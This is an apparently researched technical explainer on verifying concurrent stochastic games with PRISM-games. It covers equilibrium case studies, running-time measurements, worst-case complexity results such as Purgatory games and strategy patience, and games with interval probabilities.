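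On grids with an odd side, the probability must be slightly below 1. In every round until it reaches the centre, a robot has at least a 1/8 chance of moving diagonally, whatever direction it chooses. On a grid of side 5, both robots therefore land on the centre square after two rounds with probability at least (1/8)⁴, or 1 in 4,096. PRISM's more accurate description is that the probability is very high but lower for odd sides.

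### Why the best equilibrium can treat equal robots differently

Deadlines make the difference between even and odd grids much larger. If the deadline is one less than the side of the grid, a robot can meet it only by moving diagonally in every round. Robots that follow the diagonal meet at the centre of an odd grid but jump over each other in the middle of an even one.

On a grid of side 3 with a deadline of two rounds, each robot reaches the centre with probability 3/4 if both try, so they crash with probability 9/16. Each succeeds with probability 0.14. If robot 1 moved straight up in the first round to make way, the sum of their success probabilities would rise from 0.28 to 0.52. But robot 1's probability of success would fall to 0.02, so making way is not an equilibrium.

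With three rounds, a robot has time for a detour. The table gives the probabilities that robot 1 and robot 2 succeed for each choice in the first round, if both play as well as possible afterwards.

| | robot 2: diagonal | robot 2: detour |
|---|---|---|
| **robot 1: diagonal** | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.82, 0.68 |
| **robot 1: detour** | 0.68, 0.82 | 0.75, 0.75 |

If both robots take the same route, whether the diagonal or the detour, either one gains by switching to the other route. In the best equilibria, one robot therefore takes the diagonal and succeeds with probability 0.82, while the other takes the detour and succeeds with probability 0.68. Kwiatkowska and colleagues found such unequal equilibria on odd grids when the deadline was slightly longer than the minimum.

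The robots have identical abilities, so nothing in the model determines which should make way. PRISM-games picks the equilibrium that is better for robot 1, but real robots would need to agree in advance on which equilibrium to use. If each robot assumed it had priority, both would take the diagonal and succeed with probability only 0.37.

The inequality also depends on the error rate. If the robots always moved as intended, both would arrive within three rounds as long as at least one took the detour, so they could both take it and succeed with probability 1.

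### Sharing a channel

In several of the case studies, users interfere with each other's transmissions. In the ALOHA model, three users each have a packet to send. A user who sends alone succeeds with probability q, and the probability is lower if several send at once. After a failure, a user waits for a number of slots drawn from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1, where k is the user's failure count, capped at b_max. Raising b_max allows longer waits and makes the model larger. A waiting user has no choice to make, so most states have only one joint action for each coalition.

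Users 2 and 3 form a coalition, and user 1 acts alone. When both sides want to minimise their expected sending times, the coalition lets user 1 send first. If that fails, the coalition waits again only if user 1 can retry immediately. With a deadline, cooperation depends on the time available and on q. In a version with two users, one lets the other send first, but if that attempt fails, both send at the same time because neither has time to wait again.

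In a PRISM version of the earlier medium access model, two users share a radio channel. Each has enough energy for two transmissions and needs both to succeed. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.9 if only one user sends. If both send, both succeed with probability 0.75 and otherwise both fail. In the best equilibrium, user 1 waits until user 2 either has succeeded twice or no longer can, and then sends. Each user therefore succeeds twice with probability 0.9² = 0.81. If they always sent together, the probability would be 0.75², or about 0.56.

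The power control model extends the earlier example of two phones that interfere with each other. In this model, higher power also drains the phones' batteries, and an attempt to raise power can fail.

### How much is cooperation worth?

Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured the benefit of cooperation by computing the strategy that gives one coalition its best worst-case result. They then fixed this strategy and computed the lowest and highest results the other coalition could obtain. In every case study, at least one side did better in the equilibrium than under the fixed strategy. In all but one, neither side did worse, and in that one the gains were much larger than the losses.

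They also computed how much a player could gain by deviating from the synthesised strategies for goals without a round limit. The gain was 0 in every case, so the convergence problems that can spoil such strategies did not appear in these models.

These comparisons assume that both sides follow the equilibrium. A worst-case strategy keeps its guarantee whatever the other side does, but an equilibrium strategy may not. In the medium access example, user 1 waits because user 2 will eventually stop sending. If user 2 never used its last unit of energy, user 1 could wait forever. An engineer who controls only one agent therefore needs the worst-case value as well.

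### Use outside the original case studies

Most published applications of PRISM-games use turn-based models. PRISM's *Case Studies* lists nine further examples from the literature, all labelled turn-based, including aircraft power distribution, urban driving and mission planning for drones. The list is not exhaustive, but applied studies of concurrent games from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Research from 2026 has concentrated on methods. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* replaces exact transition probabilities with ranges, and *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) is about learning the games. Both matter for applications because the probabilities in the case studies are mostly round numbers chosen by the modellers.

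## How does running time grow with states and choices?

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also used the case studies as performance tests. They ran each one on a 2.10 GHz Intel Xeon with 16 GB of memory and recorded the number of states, the number of sweeps and the running time. They put the models and log files online, so others can repeat the measurements.

A rough estimate of the running time is

time ≈ sweeps × undecided states × time for one local game.

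The local game is the matrix game at a state, or the bimatrix game if the formula requires an equilibrium. Undecided states are those that neither the formula nor the graph analysis has settled. Building the model and analysing its graph take extra time.

### Matrix games

The table shows the largest zero-sum instance of each of four models. All four queries are for an expected reward, so the program runs value iteration twice for each, and the sweep count includes both passes. The last column is the time per state per sweep.

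| Model | States | Sweeps | Seconds | Choices in the largest games | Average choices | Microseconds per state and sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | 3,334,681 | 641 | 3,836 | 4 by 2 | 1.01 by 1.00 | 1.8 |
| Futures market, 48 months | 1,972,773 | 195 | 2,770 | 8 by 2 | 1.74 by 1.29 | 7.2 |
| Robots, grid of side 24 | 330,626 | 67 | 745 | 3 by 3 | 2.84 by 2.84 | 34 |
| User-centric network, 6 services | 714,849 | 30 | 6,762 | 16 by 8 | 2.60 by 1.96 | 315 |

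ALOHA has almost five times as many states as the user-centric network and needs 21 times as many sweeps, yet it takes little more than half the time. In nearly every ALOHA state, each coalition has only one choice, so the matrix has a single entry and the program only has to average the estimates of the possible next states. In the user-centric network, the largest matrices have 128 entries, and the program has to use linear programming to solve them.

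The user-centric network takes about 175 times as long per state and sweep as the other model, even though the program has to read about five transitions per state in both. Filling in the matrices therefore can't explain the difference, so most of the network's running time must go into solving the matrix games.

The figures in the last column are averages over easy and hard states, including settled states, which need no matrix game. In the user-centric network, the user has 2.60 choices on average, so at most 11% of the matrix games can give the user all 16 choices. If these games took up all the time, each would take at least about 3 milliseconds, ten times the average.

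As a given model grows, its mix of easy and hard states changes little, so the estimate predicts the growth in running time quite well. Each prediction below is the growth in states multiplied by the growth in sweeps, assuming that the time to solve a local game stays the same.

| Change | Predicted increase in time | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| Robots: side 12 to side 24 | 28 times | 32 times |
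| Futures market: 24 to 48 months | 4.6 times | 4.5 times |
| User-centric network: 3 to 6 services | 42 times | 37 times |
| ALOHA: b_max from 4 to 6 | 102 times | 114 times |

The two robots' positions on a grid of side l give about l⁴ states. The number of sweeps grows roughly in proportion to l, so the running time grows roughly as l⁵. Doubling the side of the grid therefore multiplies the running time by about 32.

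Kwiatkowska and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the number of states and on the choices within each coalition, rather than on the number of players. But an extra player usually adds both. On a grid of side 12, a third robot would multiply the number of states by about 144 and give one of the coalitions nine joint moves instead of three. The query for two robots took 23 seconds, so with 144 times as many states it would take almost an hour, even if the larger matrix games took no longer to solve.

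### Bimatrix games

Equilibria can take much longer to compute. On a grid of side 16, computing the expected number of steps that robot 1 can guarantee took 96.5 seconds over 48 sweeps. Finding the equilibrium with the smallest total number of steps took 3,272 seconds over 28 sweeps. Per state and sweep, the equilibrium query took about 58 times as long. This is only a rough comparison of the two kinds of local game, because one robot is hostile in the first query and both try to reach their goals in the second.

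The ratio also varies greatly between queries. When both robots had a deadline of 16 rounds on the same grid, solving the bimatrix games took 22.2 seconds, less than the 35.4 seconds for the matrix games in the corresponding zero-sum query. Solving the MDPs for states where one robot's result could no longer change took another 34.7 seconds.

The time it takes to solve a bimatrix game can change even when the number of choices stays about the same. The times in the next table leave out the MDPs.

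| Equilibrium query | States | Sweeps | Seconds | Microseconds per state and sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, expected steps, side 8 | 3,970 | 15 | 10.3 | 173 |
| Robots, expected steps, side 12 | 20,450 | 23 | 227.7 | 484 |
| Robots, expected steps, side 16 | 65,026 | 28 | 3,272 | 1,797 |
| Robots, side 8, robot 1 has 8 rounds | 36,773 | 34 | 77.2 | 62 |
| Robots, side 8, robot 1 has 16 rounds | 67,525 | 35 | 3,513 | 1,486 |
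| Medium access, 4 messages to send | 122,948 | 17 | 1,639 | 784 |
| Medium access, 6 messages to send | 138,916 | 18 | 93.6 | 37 |

When robot 1's deadline increased from 8 rounds to 16, the number of states less than doubled, but the query took 46 times as long. In the medium access model, where each user had enough energy for six transmissions, checking the larger instance was 17 times faster than checking the smaller one.

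Indifference is a likely cause of longer running times. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that a player who is indifferent between several actions can mix them in many ways, which gives the solver more equilibria to find. A robot often has several equally good routes unless its deadline is tight. Similarly, a user who needs all six transmissions to succeed has no spare transmissions.

### Counting supports

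The search for the best equilibrium of a bimatrix game has to cover every combination of used actions. If each player has n actions, the number of combinations is

(2ⁿ − 1)².

This is 49 for three actions each, 65,025 for eight and more than 4.2 billion for sixteen.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared two SMT solvers, Yices and Z3, on one-shot games with a two-hour time limit. The table shows some of the solving times for finding a social welfare equilibrium.

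| Game | Actions each | Equilibria found | Yices (s) | Z3 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random payoffs | 8 | 13 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Random payoffs | 12 | 27 | 45.6 | 422 |
| Random payoffs | 16 | 81 | 2,370 | over 7,200 |
| Correlated payoffs | 16 | 103 | 764.8 | 4,238 |
| Majority voting | 16 | 61,441 | 532.5 | 2,386 |
| Dispersion | 12 | 523,251 | 6,368 | over 7,200 |

Yices was four to ten times as fast as the other solver on the games that both finished, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues used it for the case studies.

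Running time doesn't depend only on the number of equilibria. With 16 actions, the random game took more than four times as long as the voting game, even though it had 81 equilibria and the voting game had 61,441. The solver also has to prove that no other equilibria exist, which can be harder than finding them.

In a dispersion game, the players want to choose different actions. If they use separate sets of actions, both get the highest possible payoff, so neither can gain by switching. Each of the n actions can belong to player 1, player 2 or neither, and each player needs at least one, which gives 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 combinations. In one more equilibrium, both players choose uniformly among all the actions. For n = 12, the total is 523,251, which matches the number the solver found.

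All but one of these equilibria have the largest possible sum of payoffs, yet the program finds every one. It could instead require each new equilibrium to have a larger sum than the best so far. In a dispersion game, the solver would then need at most three runs, although the last run, which proves that no equilibrium has a larger sum, might be slow.

The dispersion game was much easier when Kwiatkowska and colleagues treated the payoffs as costs. The players then want to choose the same action. Each non-empty set of actions gives one equilibrium, in which both players choose each action in that set with equal probability. With 12 actions, there are 4,095 equilibria, and Yices took 6 seconds.

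In the case studies with equilibria, no coalition has more than four choices in a state, so a local game has at most 49 combinations. With two robots in each coalition and four moves per robot, each coalition would have 16 joint actions. At the speed of the random game with 16 actions, a single sweep over 1,000 states would take 27 days. A zero-sum query for the same teams would need only a linear program for a 16 by 16 matrix at each state.

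### Graph analysis and nested formulas

Graph analysis usually takes less time than value iteration, but not always. One ALOHA query computes the highest probability that two users can guarantee of sending their packets before a deadline. Its largest instance has 2,237,981 states. Building the model took 58.4 seconds, graph analysis took 35.9 seconds, and 23 sweeps of value iteration took 9.4 seconds.

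These sweeps took about 0.2 microseconds per state, a ninth of the time per state for the ALOHA query without a deadline. The graph analysis had probably settled most of the states already, because any state after the deadline where the users have not finished has value 0. Dividing the time by the total number of states therefore understates how long each local game takes to solve.

For the robots on a grid of side 24 with a deadline of 24 rounds, graph analysis took 46.5 seconds and solving the matrix games took 185.2 seconds. In the user-centric network with six services, graph analysis took 43.4 seconds, less than 1% of the time value iteration took. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* lists graph analysis as inapplicable to properties with a round limit.

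Graph analysis can take quadratic time in the worst case, but here its time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states. For ALOHA with a deadline, it took about 16 microseconds per state with both 413,035 and 2,237,981 states.

When formulas are nested, checking one operator can take nearly all the running time. Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the earlier formula about robot 1 reaching a state where robot 2's expected journey is at least ten steps. On a grid of side 24, the inner operator took 1,235 seconds and the outer one took 22.6. For a similar formula whose inner operator involves an equilibrium, on a grid of side 16, the inner operator took 4,664 seconds and the outer one took 24.9.

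### What fits into two hours?

Kwiatkowska and colleagues solved games with more than 3 million states and almost 18 million transitions in under two hours. They put the limit at hundreds of thousands of states for zero-sum properties and tens of thousands for equilibria when players have choices in almost every state.

When the matrix games are small, the time limit alone would allow more states. If the running time for the robot game keeps growing as l⁵, where l is the side of the grid, two hours would be enough for l = 37, which gives almost 1.9 million states. But this game would have about 130 million transitions, and PRISM-games stores them individually, so it could run out of memory before reaching the time limit.

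*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* reran many of the same models in 2026 on a 3.2 GHz Apple M1 with 16 GB of memory. The zero-sum query for the robots on a grid of side 12 took 16.1 seconds instead of 23.2, with the same number of sweeps. Other queries took much longer than in 2020:

- The user-centric network with six services took 39,082 seconds, or almost 11 hours, instead of 6,762 seconds. The program needed 129 sweeps instead of 30, which accounts for most of the difference. A smaller γ, the number that replaces zero rewards in the first pass, could have this effect.
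- An equilibrium query for the medium access model took 580 seconds instead of 66, although the model had 10,591 states and the program made 25 sweeps both times. The bimatrix games themselves must therefore have taken longer. A change of SMT solver could explain a difference of this size.

The ALOHA results are harder to compare. For b_max = 5, the 2026 paper lists 2,237,981 states for the query without a deadline, four times as many as in 2020. It also lists averages of 1.00001 and 1.00002 choices for the coalitions, so at most about one matrix game in 25,000 involves a choice.

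The same paper measured how much running time increases when intervals replace exact transition probabilities. Zero-sum queries took less than twice as long. Equilibrium queries slowed down much more, because the program also has to test each candidate equilibrium for robustness. For the robots on a grid of side 12 with a deadline of 12 rounds, the time rose from 8.55 to 2,896 seconds. The largest interval game for which the program found an equilibrium within two hours had 413,035 states, but this was an ALOHA model in which the players rarely have a choice.

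### Ways to save time

Making the model smaller is often the easiest way to reduce running time. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report large gains over their earlier results, partly from faster SMT solving and partly from changes to the modelling language that made many intermediate states unnecessary.

Value iteration would also suit parallel hardware. Each local game in a sweep depends only on the estimates from the previous sweep, so a program could solve thousands of local games at once. However, no GPU or symbolic engine for concurrent stochastic games seems to have appeared by late 2026.

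Computing reliable error bounds would increase the running time. The bounded value iteration of Grobelna and colleagues solves two matrix games per undecided state in each sweep, one for each bound, so a sweep would take at least about twice as long even without the deflating step. There are no measurements yet.

Another approach avoids solving the whole game. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026) studies pursuit and evasion between two teams, and describes ordinary value iteration as requiring too much computation because each update has to solve a matrix game over the teams' joint actions. Many large chases consist of repeated encounters between a few agents, so the method solves small games between parts of the teams in advance and reuses their solutions as building blocks. This avoids the growth in both states and joint actions. But a team's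 guarantee in each small game doesn't automatically carry over to the full game, where other agents can interfere, so the approach doesn't replace model checking when an engineer needs a proven bound.

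## What are the limits in the worst case?

The measured running times come from models built for other reasons, and most are fairly easy. Complexity theory covers the hardest games of each size. Its results explain why the tools compute approximate rather than exact values, and they include games with only a handful of states on which value iteration would never finish in practice.

### Irrational values

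In an earlier variant of the snowball game, a player who hides while the thrower waits is discovered, and loses, with probability 1/2. Its value is 2 − √2. If the probability of discovery is d instead, the matrix has the rows (0, 1) for run and (1, (1 − d)v) for hide, so v = 1/(2 − (1 − d)v). The solution between 0 and 1 is

v = 1/(1 + √d).

For d = 1/4 the value is 2/3, but for most fractions it is irrational.

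An irrational value does little harm if the user only wants a few digits. Comparing it with a threshold is harder. Take one copy of the game with d = 2/4 and another with d = 3/4. Their values are 2 − √2 and 4 − 2√3. Now add a first state that leads to the first copy with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3. Its value is

(8 − 2(√2 + √3))/3,

which is at least 2/3 exactly when √2 + √3 is at most 3. The sum is about 3.15, so the answer is no.

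The same construction works for any list of whole numbers a₁, …, aₖ. The game has one copy with d = aᵢ/N² for each number, where N² is larger than all of them, and its first state leads to copy i with probability proportional to N² − aᵢ. The game's value then depends only on the sum of the square roots. Any procedure that compares game values with thresholds can therefore decide whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number.

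A calculator can settle this for two square roots. With hundreds of roots, the sum could match a whole number to a great many digits without equaling it, and the best general bounds on how many digits to check are exponential. As of November 2026, Asadi and Chatterjee still list as open whether the square-root problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly.

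They also prove a stronger lower bound by showing that the threshold question for games is at least as hard as PosSLP. This is the problem of deciding whether a program of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. Even a short program can produce an enormous number. Starting from 2, ten squarings give a number with 309 digits, and forty give one with more than 300 billion digits.

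The value of a game can be more complicated than a square root. Asadi and colleagues cite a result that every real algebraic number, meaning every real root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, is the value of some game with a single undecided state, if the ways of ending the game can have any payoffs.

### One set of inequalities for three kinds of game

The threshold question can be written as a set of inequalities. For every undecided state s and every action a of the reaching player, require

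v(s) ≥ Σ_b y_s(b) · Σₛ′ δ(s, a, b)(s′) · v(s′),

where y_s is a mixture for the blocking player, v is 1 in the target, and no v is negative. If numbers v and mixtures y satisfy all of these, the blocking player can use the mixtures to keep the probability of reaching the target from s to at most v(s). The true values, together with optimal mixtures, are one solution. So the value of s is below p exactly when the inequalities have a solution with v(s) < p.

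In an MDP the blocking player has only one action, so every y is 1 and the inequalities are linear. A linear program then finds the values in polynomial time, that is, in time at most some fixed power of the length of the input. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming from OpenAI. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm depends on the number of variables and constraints, but not on the length of the numbers in them. MDPs and the matrix games inside value iteration can both be solved as linear programs, so both benefit in theory.

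In a turn-based game, the blocking player still has choices but never needs to randomise, so each y can be 0 or 1. Once the right choices are known, the rest is a linear program. Those choices are thus a short proof that the value is at most p, and a strategy for the reaching player is a short proof that it is at least p. The threshold question is therefore in both NP and co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.

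In 1995, Ludwig's *A subexponential randomized algorithm for the simple stochastic game problem* gave a subexponential algorithm for turn-based reachability games, meaning that its running time grows more slowly than any exponential. A better bound followed in October 2026. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes a preprint by OpenAI with an algorithm that takes 2 to the power O((log L)²) steps, where L is the length of the input. This running time, called quasipolynomial, grows faster than any fixed power of L but far more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm decides from which states a player can keep the long-run average reward at or above 0. It can also decide whether the reaching player can win with probability at least p, if the target has a reward of 1 − p in every round, all other states have −p, and the rewards are multiplied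 by a common denominator to make them whole numbers.

Lu and colleagues give a polynomial algorithm for games with a fixed number k of states where chance decides the next move. It replaces one such state at a time with an exit whose payoff is unknown, then searches for the payoff consistent with the rest of the game. The exponent in the running time grows like 2ᵏ, so the method suits games with very few such states. Most models written for a probabilistic model checker involve chance nearly everywhere. According to Asadi and Chatterjee, it is still an open question whether turn-based games have a polynomial algorithm when k is not fixed.

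In a concurrent game, the y's can be any probabilities, and each inequality multiplies them by the unknown v's. The snowball game with slipping shows the effect on a small scale. If the thrower throws with probability q, the inequalities for run and hide are

- v ≥ (1 − q)(1 + v)/3,
- v ≥ q + (1 − q)v.

The second inequality simplifies to qv ≥ q, so v ≥ 1 or q = 0. If q = 0, the first inequality gives v ≥ 1/2. So no solution has v < 1/2, which confirms that the value is at least 1/2.

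The algebra here takes two lines, but in general the question is whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This problem is called the existential theory of the reals, and the class of problems that reduce to it is ∃ℝ. ∃ℝ contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

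The inequalities express "the value is below p" as a statement of this kind, so "the value is at least p" is the negation of such a statement. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that "the value is at least p" can also be written as a statement of this kind.

| | Is the value at least p? | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Turn-based game | NP and co-NP; quasipolynomial time | quasipolynomial time |
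| Concurrent game | ∃ℝ and its complement; at least as hard as PosSLP | TFNP (explained below) |

The known upper bound on ∃ℝ improved in 2026. In June, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still posed as an open question whether ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE built from machines that can tell whether more than half of exponentially many possibilities pass a test. Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, answers yes with a proof written almost entirely by ChatGPT, and OpenAI released a similar proof a week later. Meiburg's version puts ∃ℝ at the fourth level of the hierarchy, and OpenAI's at the twenty-sixth. This also lowers the upper bound for the threshold question for concurrent games. It doesn't give a usable algorithm, since even the first level of the hierarchy contains all of NP. Grobelna and colleagues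 note that solvers for the existential theory of the reals perform worse in practice than more general methods whose worst case is doubly exponential.

### A small game that takes trillions of sweeps

Approximation avoids the problem of thresholds, but value iteration can still be extremely slow. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen study a family of games called Purgatory in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the rules as follows. A guard hides a number between 1 and m, and a prisoner tries to guess it. The prisoner escapes after N correct guesses in a row. A guess that is too high loses the game, and one that is too low sends the prisoner back to the first guess.

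With one guess and two numbers, this game is the snowball game without slipping, where guessing 1 corresponds to hiding and guessing 2 to running. With one guess and three numbers, it is the game from the section on graph analysis in which each side has three actions.

Every position has value 1, whatever N and m are. How fast do the estimates get there? With two numbers, suppose the estimate for the first guess is 1 − x. Updating the positions from the last guess back to the first gives the new estimate

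1/(1 + x + x² + … + x^(2ᴺ − 1)).

When the error x is small, each sweep reduces it by only about x^(2ᴺ), where N is the number of guesses. For an error of 0.1, the reduction is about 0.01 with one guess, 0.0001 with two and 0.00000001 with three.

| Guesses in a row | Sweeps to reach 0.9 | Sweeps to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 2 | about 400 | about 340,000 |
| 3 | about 1.6 million | about 14 trillion |
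| 4 | about 75 trillion | about 7 × 10²⁸ |

The game with four guesses has six states, including the two where play has ended.

This growth is doubly exponential because the number of states appears in the exponent of an exponent. According to Grobelna and colleagues, the 2010 paper proves both lower and upper bounds of this kind for value iteration, so the growth is never worse than doubly exponential. For strategy iteration, the lower bound shows that after fewer than 2^(m^(N/4)) rounds, the computed value of the first position is still below 4m^(−N/2). With two numbers (m = 2) and 28 guesses (N = 28), the value would still be below 0.00025 after 10³⁸ rounds.

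A program that stops once the changes between sweeps are small would not run for that long. With ten guesses and a relative tolerance of one in a million, it would stop after about 80,000 sweeps and return roughly 0.013 for a game whose value is 1. Also computing an upper bound, as bounded value iteration does, would reveal the error.

### Does graph analysis get round the problem?

In Purgatory as it stands, all the positions are limit-sure, and the limit-sure algorithm detects this in quadratic time. PRISM-games would miss it because it checks only for almost-sure states, and the positions in Purgatory, like the hiding place in the snowball game, are not almost-sure.

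A very small change makes the shortcut useless. Suppose the last door jams one time in a million, so a prisoner who guesses everything correctly escapes with probability 0.999999 and otherwise loses. Every position then has value 0.999999, so none is limit-sure and none has value 0. Value iteration's estimates are the old ones multiplied by 0.999999, so it converges as slowly as before.

A cleverer program might treat reaching the last door as the target and detect that the prisoner can do that limit-surely. This wouldn't help either in the Purgatory Duel, a variant by Chatterjee and colleagues. Before each attempt, a fair coin decides which player is the prisoner and which is the guard, and the blocking player wins if play goes on forever. The value before the toss is 1/2, and the number of different values in the game grows in proportion to N, so the values don't all depend on a single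 event.

Other small changes remove the difficulty. In the game with three guesses and two numbers, suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of ending in defeat. The value of the first position falls from 1 to about 0.44, and a few hundred sweeps bring the error below one millionth. The slow games depend on retries that carry no risk. A model in which every round has a noticeable chance of ending the play is much less likely to behave like Purgatory, which may partly explain why the case studies needed at most a few hundred sweeps.

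### Patience

The patience of a strategy is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability that it uses. A strategy that chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss has patience 2. In the snowball game without slipping, the hider needs a patience of 100 to guarantee a 0.99 probability of winning, since the hider must run with probability 0.01.

In Purgatory with two numbers, the prisoner can guarantee a 1 − ε chance of winning by guessing 2 with a probability of about ε^(2ᵏ), where k is the number of correct guesses still needed after this one. For ε = 0.01, the probabilities for the last three guesses are roughly 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². Ten guesses from the end, the probability is 10⁻¹⁰²⁴. The smallest positive number in double-precision arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a program using that format would round this probability to 0. A prisoner who never guesses 2 at that point can be kept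 from ever winning.

No memoryless strategy does fundamentally better. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a proof that for large N, even guaranteeing an escape probability of 4m^(−N/2), which is close to 0, requires a patience of at least 2^(m^(N/3)). This requirement also explains why strategy iteration is slow. Hansen and his co-authors show that the strategy computed in round t has a patience of at most about 2.72 · m · t on these games, so reaching a doubly exponential patience takes doubly exponentially many rounds.

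The guard in Purgatory doesn't need such tiny probabilities, because the guard's value is 0 and every strategy is optimal. Chatterjee and colleagues built the Purgatory Duel to show that a blocking player can need them, which was previously unknown. In this game, both players need doubly exponential patience. The result surprised the researchers because blocking players always have an optimal memoryless strategy, and in other games with that property, such as those with discounted rewards, exponential patience is enough.

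If the number of different values in the game stays below a fixed limit, exponential patience is enough for the blocking player, and the strategy can be written with polynomially many digits. The reaching player may need doubly exponential patience even when the only values are 0 and 1, as in Purgatory.

### Other ways to approximate the value

The usual way to put a game in NP is to guess a good strategy and check it. A 2004 paper claimed to do this for approximating concurrent games. According to Asadi and Chatterjee, others found in 2008 that the proof was wrong, and the patience results then ruled out the direct approach, because writing down the probabilities can take exponential space.

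Frederiksen and Miltersen got around this in 2013 by writing a strategy's probabilities as floating-point numbers, with a few significant digits and an exponent. The number 10⁻¹⁰²⁴ is then as easy to store as 10⁻³. Such a strategy always has a description of polynomial size, but checking it was still hard. To search through the opponent's replies, their method needed an oracle for NP, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in one step.

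Asadi and Chatterjee removed the oracle in November 2026. They proved that approximating the value of a concurrent game is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. They also state that if the value is known to be either at least p + ε or at most p − ε, deciding which case holds is in both NP and co-NP. Approximating the value of a turn-based game is also in TFNP. The known lower bound is that concurrent games are at least as hard as turn-based ones. Turn-based games have a quasipolynomial algorithm, so that bound is no evidence that concurrent games take exponential time.

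These results describe how hard the problem is and don't come with practical programs. Among methods that a computer could actually run, the differences lie in how the cost depends on states and actions:

- Value iteration and strategy iteration may need doubly exponentially many rounds in the number of states. The number of actions m is the base of the inner exponent, so it matters less than N.
- Recursive bisection narrows down the value of one state at a time, solving a smaller game at each step. For a fixed number of states, it takes polynomial time however many actions there are. As the number of states grows, Grobelna and colleagues report, its cost is doubly exponential even in the best case.
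- Oliu-Barton's method is the only known one whose cost is singly exponential in the number of states. It replaces the whole game by large matrix games in which each row and each column stands for a complete deterministic memoryless strategy.

With three actions per state, a game with ten states has 59,049 such strategies per player, and a game with twenty has about 3.5 billion. The robot models in the case studies had hundreds of thousands of states, so value iteration is more practical for them than Oliu-Barton's method. On Purgatory with ten guesses, value iteration is hopelessly slow, while Oliu-Barton's method would have only 1,024 rows if m = 2. Grobelna and colleagues recall that value iteration also usually beats linear programming on MDPs, even though it is exponential in the worst case.

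### Equilibria

For two players with separate payoffs, finding any equilibrium of even a single bimatrix game is PPAD-complete. PPAD contains search problems in which a solution must exist because a path with one known end must have another. The labelled polytopes from the section on equilibria give such a path. A program starts from an artificial pair in which neither player uses any action, drops one label, and moves from corner to corner while keeping all the other labels. When the missing label reappears, the program has found an equilibrium. The path never repeats a corner, but on some games it is exponentially long. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of October's results, includes a PCP theorem for PPAD. Theorems of this type bear on how hard it is to find approximate solutions.

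Model checking requires more than finding an arbitrary equilibrium. Deciding whether a bimatrix game has an equilibrium whose payoffs sum to at least a given number is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists only if P = NP. Answering a query for a social welfare equilibrium involves solving this problem for the local game at every state. The number of equilibria can also grow exponentially with the number of actions, as in dispersion games. Using correlated equilibria avoids both difficulties in the local games.

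In games on graphs where several players each want to reach a target quickly, deciding whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium gets every player to their target within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This holds even if the players take turns and nothing is random.

Equilibria can also require tiny probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if at least one player has a reachability goal, there are games in which every player needs doubly exponential patience in any ε-equilibrium made of memoryless strategies. If all players have safety goals, exponential patience is enough. With a fixed number of players, such an equilibrium has a description short enough to guess and check, and the problem of finding one is in TFNP.

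## Can the method handle uncertain probabilities and continuous states?

The methods described so far need a finite list of states and an exact probability for every transition. Engineers often have neither, because robots and cars move through continuous space and engineers estimate probabilities from data. Researchers have extended the model to handle continuous states and uncertain probabilities. In both cases, value iteration still solves a matrix game at every step, but some of its guarantees change.

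### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

In an interval concurrent stochastic game, the modeller gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* again lets nature choose the true probabilities, this time against the player whose guarantee the program computes. If δ can be any transition function that fits the intervals, the robust value of a state s is

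sup over σ of inf over τ and δ of P(s, σ, τ, δ).

A strategy that guarantees 0.9 in this sense reaches the target with probability at least 0.9, no matter which of the allowed probabilities are the true ones.

In value iteration, nature affects only the entries of the matrix game. The entry for actions a and b becomes

min over δ(s, a, b) of Σₛ′ δ(s, a, b)(s′) · v(s′).

Finding this minimum takes little more than sorting the successors by value. The program first gives every successor the lower bound on its probability. It then assigns the remaining probability from the lowest value up, filling each successor to its upper bound before moving to the next.

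Suppose that in the snowball game with slipping, nobody has measured how slippery the ground is. If the hider runs while the thrower waits, the probabilities of getting home, staying in the hiding place and falling each lie between 0.2 and 0.4. The lower bounds use up 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to hand out. Falling is worth 0 and rises to 0.4. Staying is worth v and also rises to 0.4. Getting home stays at 0.2. The matrix is

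| | throw | wait |
|---|---|---|
| **run** | 0 | 0.2 + 0.4v |
| **hide** | 1 | v |

For v below 1/3 there is no saddle point, and the formula for two-by-two games gives the update

v → (1 + 2v)/(6 − 3v).

The estimates (0.167, 0.242, 0.282 and so on) approach 1/3, whereas the value with exact probabilities was 1/2. The hider can guarantee 1/3 by running in each round with any fixed probability above 0 and up to 2/3. If nature chose probabilities to favour the hider instead, the value would be 2/3, so the value lies between 1/3 and 2/3 for any probabilities within the intervals.

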